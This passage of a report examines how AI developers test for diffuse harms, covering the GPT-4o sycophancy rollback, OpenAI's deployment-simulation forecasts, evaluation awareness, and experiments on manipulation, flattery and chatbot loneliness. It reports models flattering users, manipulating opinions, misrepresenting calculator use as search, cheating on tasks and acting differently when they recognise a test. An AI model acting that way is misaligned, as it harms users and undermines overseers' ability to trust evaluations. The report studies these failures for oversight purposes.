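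The formula assumes that a developer can fix what the test finds, which may not be true of job losses. It also needs realistic values. Researchers can measure d by comparing test results with later behaviour, but L is much harder to estimate when nobody can trace the harm.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug normally keeps the same active ingredient while it is on sale, so a five-year study still describes what patients are taking. AI developers replace their models so often that a five-year study of a chatbot would probably describe one that nobody used any more.

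The FDA partly addresses changing products by asking for less evidence when a manufacturer makes a minor change to a familiar device. This requires knowing which changes are minor. Engineers can compare two pacemaker leads and say which materials and connections are new. This is harder with AI models because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, their behaviour can change quickly and unpredictably.

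Drugs also mostly affect the people who take them. There are exceptions, such as vaccines, but a typical trial can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. AI can affect both groups. Suppose researchers give a model to half the law firms in a city. Those firms win clients from the others and increase their staff by 4%, while the others cut theirs by 10%. In the trial, the model would appear to help employment by 14 percentage points. But if the two groups started the same size, the city has lost 3% of its legal jobs. Homogenization raises a similar problem, because people without the model still read what its users write.

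Finally, a clinical trial needs an outcome that everyone accepts. The FDA and the manufacturer agree on one, such as the rate of major cardiac events for a heart stent, before the trial starts. Most diffuse harms have no such outcome. If a chatbot's users report being happier but see their friends less often, its developer can point to the first result and its critics to the second. The formula makes this disagreement harder to avoid, because h, L and C must all be in the same unit. Someone has to decide how much variety of opinion is worth a month's delay to a useful product, and two people who agree on every measurement could still give different answers.

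## Whether lab tests predict how a released model behaves

A pre-release test is worth running only if it catches enough of the defects that would otherwise reach users. In the best-known case of sycophancy, pre-release testing failed to stop a flawed update. OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users far too much. The update had mostly looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the people who tried it before the full release seemed to like it.

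### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check that the company ran on new versions of its models:

- Offline evaluations: automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, covering things like maths, coding and personality.
- Expert testing: experienced staff talk to the model to see whether its replies seem right.
- Safety evaluations: tests that can block a release, mostly concerned with direct harm by malicious users.
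- A/B tests: a small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how they use it.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluations and A/B test over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

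OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company wasn't checking whether its models followed it. It had some tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to block releases.

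The A/B test is the more worrying failure, because it involved real users and still gave a misleading result. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, and a test that measures approval will tend to reward it. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A limited release of the kind some economists recommend would fail in the same way if the developer only asked people whether they liked the model.

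OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, which removed much of the bad behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days, but OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a very large number of people could have received the flattery.

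Monitoring worked quickly here partly because the conditions were unusually favourable. The change was sudden, anyone could see it in a single reply, and OpenAI still had the old version. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each of ten updates, users would have had no sudden change to complain about.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough proxy or testers' impressions, and even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and, in some cases, an early trial for users who volunteer feedback. These commitments fit poorly with the measurability criterion in the Preparedness Framework it had published the month before, because OpenAI now accepted that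 it might have to hold back a model over something it couldn't measure well.

### From a discovery in use to a standard test

OpenAI turned emotional reliance from a research topic into a standard test over the following months. It uses the term for an unhealthy attachment to the model, such as giving up real relationships or neglecting obligations for it. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025, it did not yet have a standard test for emotional reliance. It reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy reliance, but still listed long conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed work.

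OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how the company measured unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT and retrained the model to respond to it. Staff first wrote a detailed guide to what unhealthy attachment looks like and how the model should respond, which outside clinicians reviewed. Staff then used real conversations, tests and user research to find where the problem occurred. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened attachment. It then retrained the model and measured again.

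The new test has more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models were handling badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). When OpenAI ran the test retrospectively on the August version of GPT-5, 50.7% of the replies were acceptable, compared with 97.6% for the October version. OpenAI added the test to its standard set for future releases and confirmed in its GPT-5.1 documentation that the test had become part of its review before release.

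The improvement is probably real but smaller than these scores suggest. A test made from one model's failures will make that model look bad, and a model with different weaknesses may score much better without being much better overall. In the test, the share of unacceptable replies fell by about 95%, from 49.3% to 2.4%. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated a drop of about 80% in replies that fell short of its guidelines. This comparison is rough because the two measurements use somewhat different standards. The clinicians who rated replies on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

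This is a good way for a developer to use what monitoring finds, because once the test exists, an update that brings back the old behaviour is much less likely to go unnoticed. But people had already used models with the fault before the test was created, and the test may not stay useful for long. OpenAI had earlier replaced its standard tests for disallowed content because recent models scored almost perfectly on them, and a model that scores 97.6% on this test also has little room to improve.

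Error rates on such hard tests also don't represent average traffic, as OpenAI warns. A model that fails 2.4% of difficult conversations might fail one ordinary conversation in 10,000, or one in a million.

### Forecasting the rate of bad replies

Deployment simulation is OpenAI's attempt to estimate the ordinary rate before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure in five steps:

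1. Sample: pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Regenerate: have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Audit: search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Forecast: have another model grade every reply, using fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
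5. Check: after release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For example, if 11 of 100,000 regenerated replies encourage unhealthy dependence, the developer forecasts a rate of 11 per 100,000. A few weeks after release, it can check whether the forecast was right. An ordinary test score isn't a forecast of the rate after release, so nobody can check it this way.

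Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of bad behaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. Sycophancy was not among them. The closest were emotional reliance and a mental health category for replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

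The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Category | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

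Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while falsely presenting this as a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their automated audit would have discovered it before release. That is encouraging because most tests can only find faults that someone has already thought of, but it is a single case, and the fault was fairly common. The team's later forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was too low by a factor of 21.

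The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### Comparing the forecasts with simpler methods

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with an older kind of test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine categories of disallowed content across three changes of model. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them, and the older tests did so in 7.

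Three of the six cases that the older tests got wrong concerned extremist content. The models had failure rates of zero on the older prompts on that topic, so the tests couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without these three cases, the simulation gets 9 out of 10 right and the older tests get 7. Much of the simulation's lead therefore comes from detecting faults that the older prompts no longer provoke.

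A cruder method, which assumes that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model, did surprisingly well for GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average by the team's main statistical measure. Many rates barely changed between the two models, and for those the simulation had little room to improve on the cruder method.

The main reason to test is to find out whether a fault is about to become more common, which developers can never learn from that assumption. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer than the assumption in 8. However, a developer can't know before release which categories those will be. If the simulation predicts a large rise, the developer has to decide whether to believe the prediction, and errors like the one for calculator hacking make that harder.

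Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI puts the median at 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. This is precise enough to distinguish a rare fault from a common one, but not to enforce a strict limit. If a release gate allowed at most 12 bad replies per 100,000, an error of this size could easily change whether the model passed.

### The miss on emotional reliance

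The forecast for emotional reliance was 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below the rate with GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 32.1, about two and a half times the GPT-5.2 rate. At the billion replies a day assumed earlier, that would be 321,000 bad replies a day instead of the expected 106,000. A developer who relied on this forecast would have expected a small improvement and had no reason to delay the release. The simulation also predicted a slight fall in the rate for the mental health category, which instead rose by about half.

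Two categories for one model are too few to show that the method is worse at predicting faults involving a relationship with the user. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how web tools behave. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for emotional reliance was about threefold, so these differences probably caused at least part of it. The team has since fixed one of the main suspected differences, and better engineering may improve the next forecast.

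The rates also vary after release. For a typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing system prompts during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. A developer who compares one week before a release with one week after it could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

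### What replaying one reply leaves out

A simulated conversation contains only one reply from the new model. Suppose a woman has sent an assistant 30 messages about a quarrel with her brother, and the old model's replies have been even-handed throughout. The simulation gives the new model this conversation and has it generate the next reply. If the new model would have taken her side from the second message, the conversation might have gone quite differently, but the simulation tests it only on the conversation that actually happened.

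Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns of conversation didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. But their graders judged only the final reply in each conversation, so the result suggests only that one turn is enough to estimate how often single replies go wrong.

The sample also leaves out users who refuse permission, temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People who confide in ChatGPT about their marriage may be more likely than others to use temporary chats or refuse permission. If so, the simulation would miss some of the conversations most relevant to emotional reliance.

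OpenAI also tests longer interactions. In October 2025, it reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In 2026, it tested short safety summaries across several conversations. In that test, safe replies by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. Tests like these could cover some of what replaying one reply leaves out, though mainly for crises.

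Outsiders who repeat the simulation with WildChat's public conversations can expect less accurate forecasts. Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own recent data. With WildChat, the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use it to notice a big difference between models, but would often get a small one wrong. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they also reflect few of the habits people have developed since.

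### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort a safety test. The model might behave more carefully during the test than after release, as people often do when taking a driving test.

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use by showing it complete transcripts of its own behaviour and asking which each one came from. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type of test. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests. Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

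These figures are for a model that was asked to look for a test. GPT-5.2 raised the possibility much less often without being asked. Its written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test 26.8% of the time in tests for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge), 1.2% in tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work is scored), and 0.018% in real use. Written reasoning may miss some cases, though. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it examined, and warns that a model can act on its awareness without mentioning it.

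People usually worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that suppressing a model's awareness of the test made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding awareness made it less common. In that case, a developer who saw only the ordinary test results would overestimate the model's safety.

OpenAI has since found the opposite error, in which tests made models look less safe than they were in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. They compared how the agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests.

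Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that the task was a test, which made no significant difference. Telling a model the test's true purpose, or a false one, moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. Suppose an agent believes a test is about finishing the job at any cost. It may ignore a note that says not to open a folder, even though it would have respected the same note in a real office.

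In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose of a test matters more than the bare fact of it, because the added line also told the model what the benchmark was measuring. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one task.

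The same pattern appears in a smaller open model. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning Qwen3-32B wrote before answering risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits.

To correct for evaluation awareness, a developer has to measure the gap between a model's behavior in each test and in real use, because it can't assume that the model always behaves a bit worse in real use. OpenAI has started to track this gap. Anthropic measures how often awareness affects its models' choices. In its audits, internal signals linked awareness to a choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points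 out that the company gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

None of these experiments measured sycophancy. A model may treat a short factual question containing a deliberate mistake as an accuracy test and correct the mistake, then agree with a similar one in the middle of a long, friendly chat. The test would then underestimate the model's sycophancy. It could also overestimate sycophancy if the model treated the question as a test of how well it follows the user's lead.

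*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making tests look more like real use and limiting what models learn about tests in training. Replayed conversations already make chat tests look more like real use. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because an unreleased model can't safely send real emails or change real files during a test. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses and gave it information such as the original conversation and a copy of the files. When a model then had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. It had chosen the simulated one only 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked that information.

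Outsiders are beginning to check these methods too. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week project, starting in December 2026, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce controls its own report but can't publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. In the same month, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, so the company is not treating simulation as a replacement for the others.

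### Testing for sycophancy itself

Sycophancy benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts for comparing models, differ in what they measure. The simplest design uses questions with known answers. After the model answers correctly, the user objects without giving a reason, and the tester records whether the model changes its answer. This is easy to grade, but it covers a small part of what went wrong with GPT-4o, which also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

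Another design tests for flattery. The tester submits the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compares the scores. If the plan gets an 8 when it belongs to the user and a 5 when it doesn't, the model is flattering the user. The tester can tell this without knowing what score the plan deserves. The tester can also describe a dispute from each person's side in turn. A model that tells both people they are right is probably agreeing with whoever is speaking.

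There is no strong reason to expect these designs to rank models in the same order. A developer can train a model to stick to its arithmetic when a user disputes it without making the model more honest about a bad poem. A single sycophancy score therefore means little unless the reader knows which design produced it, and a developer that can choose among several designs has an incentive to publish the most favorable score.

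A benchmark that predicts behaviour in use would be more valuable than one that only agrees with other benchmarks. A developer could test whether a sycophancy benchmark does this by adding sycophancy to the categories in a deployment simulation, which OpenAI says can estimate any property of a model in use. After every release, the developer would grade real replies for sycophancy and check whether the benchmark had correctly predicted a rise or fall. A benchmark no better than a coin toss would be right about three releases in a row one time in eight, so it would take five correct predictions in a row to bring the probability of a lucky streak below 5%. The three model changes that Williams and colleagues studied took about seven months, so five would take around a year at that pace.

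## Whether a model's behaviour predicts harm to people

A benchmark that correctly predicts how often a model will flatter its users still can't measure how the flattery affects them. A reply usually harms someone only if they believe it and act on it, and doing so leaves them worse off.

The number of bad replies a model gives is a useful proxy for harm if models that give more of them also do more harm. The direct test would be to count the bad replies from several models and measure what happens to the people who use each one. The main experiments so far are narrower. They use instructions to make one model behave better or worse, then compare the effects on people.

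### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

For Google DeepMind's study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each person considered a question about public policy, investment or health supplements and gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of flip cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The model always had a hidden goal of arguing for one side, and in half the conversations it was also told to use manipulative tactics.

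Afterward, people gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The table shows how many of those who started on the opposite side switched.

| Subject | Flip cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

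The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. In those, the share of replies containing a tactic more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate people, but the instruction made no significant difference to people's opinions, their willingness to sign a petition or their donations.

Replacing the cards with a conversation had a much larger effect, adding about 14 percentage points to the share who switched sides on policy. Most of the model's influence must have come from something other than the manipulative tactics that were counted. The model may have been good at supplying arguments. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others in which the number of facts in a model's replies did more to persuade people than tailoring the replies to them.

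In some other cases, the instruction to manipulate did make people more likely to switch sides on health, and more likely to commit further to an investment they already preferred (49% against 42%). It is hard to say whether manipulative tactics caused these effects without a count of the tactics used in those conversations.

A total count may also combine tactics that work with tactics that backfire. In the policy conversations, people changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations are exploratory, and the cause could run the other way, since a model might appeal to guilt after a person resists. In difficult cases, the automated grader agreed with human judges only 57% of the time. Such grading errors could hide a real link between particular tactics and outcomes,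 though they hardly explain why more than three times as many manipulative replies made so little difference.

The study tested only one model, so it does not show whether a model that manipulates often is more influential than one that rarely does. Its results are still a good reason not to treat a ranking of models by their tactics as a ranking of harm. Counting tactics remains useful for measuring the harm in the process.

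The study also didn't measure harm directly. It used invented supplements, investment funds and charities, so nobody could lose their savings or damage their health. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tested only Americans could easily misjudge the effect elsewhere. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, warns that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

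### What flattery does to a quarrel

The evidence linking behaviour to an effect on people is stronger for sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. They also sided with the user in 51% of a set of disputes that readers of an online forum had judged against the user.

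The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic replies on these seven-point scales.

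| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, as one would expect, since people know more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read. Willingness to repair still fell by about 10%, a noticeable effect for a single conversation. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and half of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

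A friendlier tone made no significant difference to either judgment, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. The finding about tone matters for testing because OpenAI's expert testers had worried mostly about tone and style before the GPT-4o update. A developer could make a sycophantic model sound more sober without changing its effect on people's quarrels.

However, the experiments compare two extremes. According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues told the other chatbot in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. They didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. A developer that reduces its model's endorsement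 rate from 50% to 40% can't use these results to work out how much harm it has prevented.

It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. Someone who owes an apology and doesn't give one has probably made things worse, but someone who stops apologising for a partner's bad behaviour may be better off.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) fills some of these gaps with a longer experiment. It assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot made contact with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. This bears more directly on the worry about long relationships than a single quarrel does, although three weeks is still short.

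### Why satisfaction scores mislead

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and, in both the live chats and the first imagined disputes, were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer that tracked only these scores would see an improvement while its model made people less willing to settle their disputes.

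This happens because users rate a reply while they are enjoying its approval and before they know its consequences. They don't yet know whether a friend will stop calling, for example, and the friend doesn't get to rate the reply. Asking users whether the advice was fair wouldn't solve the problem, because Cheng and colleagues found that people described the sycophantic chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one.

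The same thing happens outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model on such ratings can therefore make the distortion worse, much as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. Asking users a month later whether they regret taking the advice would be a better check, though few may answer.

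### A month with a chatbot

Loneliness and dependence probably take longer to develop than a bad decision about a quarrel. In the best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

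The first version of the paper reported several differences between these groups, including that people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, at least at ordinary levels of use. But Fang and colleagues report in a revised abstract that the assigned conditions had no significant effects, so these differences are not good evidence that one design is safer than another.

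The first version also found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. A breakup in the second week, for example, could explain both someone's extra hours with ChatGPT and their loneliness. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, as did time with other people, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out an effect of the season or the holidays.

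Most participants were also light users. Use averaged 5.3 minutes a day across participants, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Four weeks of such light use can't show whether attachment grows over a year, whether people adapt and lose interest, or what happens to the few who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

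The trial could also have missed effects that matter across a large population. Each of the three versions of the chatbot had about 327 users. With groups of that size and a yes-or-no measure of loneliness, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of lonely users from 20% only if it reaches about 29% or 30%. The trial used rating scales, which are more sensitive, but it could still have missed a small effect.

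A larger trial has since included people without a chatbot. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the trial, which followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days and was reported in a working paper from the research network CESifo. Half had personal conversations with chatbots, and the rest lived as usual. The chatbot group found the conversations pleasant but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the others. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

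This is the strongest evidence so far that chatbots can cause loneliness, because the trial assigned chatbot use at random. It applies most directly to people whom researchers ask to talk to a chatbot about their lives. People who choose to do so may respond differently. The trial also lasted no longer than the one by MIT and OpenAI.

Some longer studies are more favourable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness chatbot improved in well-being compared with students who weren't. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that severely lonely students in China who used a companion chatbot were less lonely after one, three and five months. The severely lonely students had more to gain than most people, and the chatbots in both studies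 were made to give emotional support.

Whether a chatbot appears harmful also depends on what it is compared with. In a two-week trial with 296 new university students, a supportive chatbot did no more for loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while texting a random fellow student helped (UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). A chatbot may therefore be harmless compared with a journal but still do harm if it replaces a friend.

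Surveys can cover longer periods. Folk and Dunn questioned 2,149 people in four countries over 12 months. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that lonelier people later used chatbots more, and that greater use was followed by more loneliness. But greater use was not followed by a fall in a broader measure of social connection, and fewer than half the participants completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn urge caution. The survey can show which change came first, but not whether some other problem in a person's life caused both.

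These results are too mixed for a model's warmth to predict how much harm it will cause. The same affectionate reply might comfort a student who has nobody to talk to and lead another to stay home instead of seeing friends.

### What conversation logs add

Conversation logs record how people use a model when nobody has set them a task. Sharma and colleagues used automated graders to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that Claude might leave someone with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values.

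Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. Many of the conversations in a test that samples ordinary prompts would therefore carry little risk.

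Users in the logs also asked for personal guidance, such as whether they were in the wrong, what a partner really felt or what to write in a message. In the worrying cases, Claude declared people the users knew "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote complete messages that the users seemed to send unchanged. False beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and rarely from Claude inventing facts, so a test for invented facts would miss most of these cases.

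Sometimes the logs even contain evidence of harm. In 0.048% of conversations, someone appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these people had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In another 0.018%, someone had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, and a typical complaint was "it wasn't me".

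Researchers can find such cases only if the user returns to the same conversation and mentions what happened. Most people who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they saw no reason to complain. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases in which Claude had distorted someone's moral judgment, but they don't take this as evidence that there were none. They think their figures are probably lower bounds.

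Each conversation was also analysed separately for privacy reasons, so someone who had 200 slightly flattering conversations in a year would look like 200 people with a minor problem. Logs also contain no comparison group. If a woman leaves her husband after Claude calls him abusive, the log can't show whether she would have left anyway, or whether leaving was the right decision.

User ratings suggest that the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The cause could be a change in the models, in who sends feedback, or in how much those people trust AI.

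### Human trials before release

A developer could run a controlled trial with volunteers before a general release. The trial would measure effects on people rather than the model's replies, and would expose thousands of people to a possible fault instead of hundreds of millions. Google has done something similar with Gemini 3 Pro, which it tested using the method from its manipulation study. It reported early results in the documents published with the model.

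Paying participants is fairly cheap. Cheng and colleagues paid $4 for a 20-minute session, or $12 an hour, which comes to $3,200 for the 800 people in their live chats, before the cost of screening volunteers. At the same rate, five minutes a day for 90 days would cost $90 a person. Earlier, detecting a rise in loneliness from 20% to 21% required about 51,200 people. Paying all of them would cost:

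51,200 × $90 ≈ $4.6 million

Staff and surveys would add to the cost, but a leading AI company could afford it. Time is the bigger obstacle. The four OpenAI models in the deployment simulation study came out a little over two months apart on average. A single-session trial would fit easily into that schedule, and a 28-day trial might just fit. By the end of a 90-day trial, the company would probably have a newer model ready.

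Ethics limits what a trial can measure. Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and explained the deception afterward because, they say, researchers can't justify causing real harm. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people. Children and people in a crisis may be at greatest risk, but researchers also have the most reason to exclude them. A trial that finds no harm in healthy adults is therefore weak evidence that these groups are safe. Google DeepMind is still working out how to study manipulation ethically when the stakes are higher, such as in discussions of deeply held beliefs.

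Simulated people avoid the ethical problem, but they can't become lonely and may behave differently from real people. When Akbulut and colleagues instructed Gemini to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies to human participants contained manipulative tactics, compared with 64.5% of its replies to a model playing their part.

The ethical objection is weaker when a company compares a new model with the one already on sale, because it isn't deliberately making either model harmful. Companies already do this in A/B tests, but usually without a good measure of the outcome. If OpenAI had asked a few thousand consenting users of the GPT-4o update about a quarrel they were having, and asked again a week later, it might have learned something that their ratings didn't show.

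Trials can also show which behaviours are worth counting. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusts a model's internal activity to make it seek a closer or more distant relationship with the user. In one experiment, 1,506 British adults used such a model once, and most returned for a follow-up a month later. In another, participants used one repeatedly. Setting the behaviour at several levels can show how its effect on people changes as it gets stronger. Developers need this kind of evidence to choose a maximum rate for a release gate, and they can't get it by comparing only a very sycophantic model with a very critical one.

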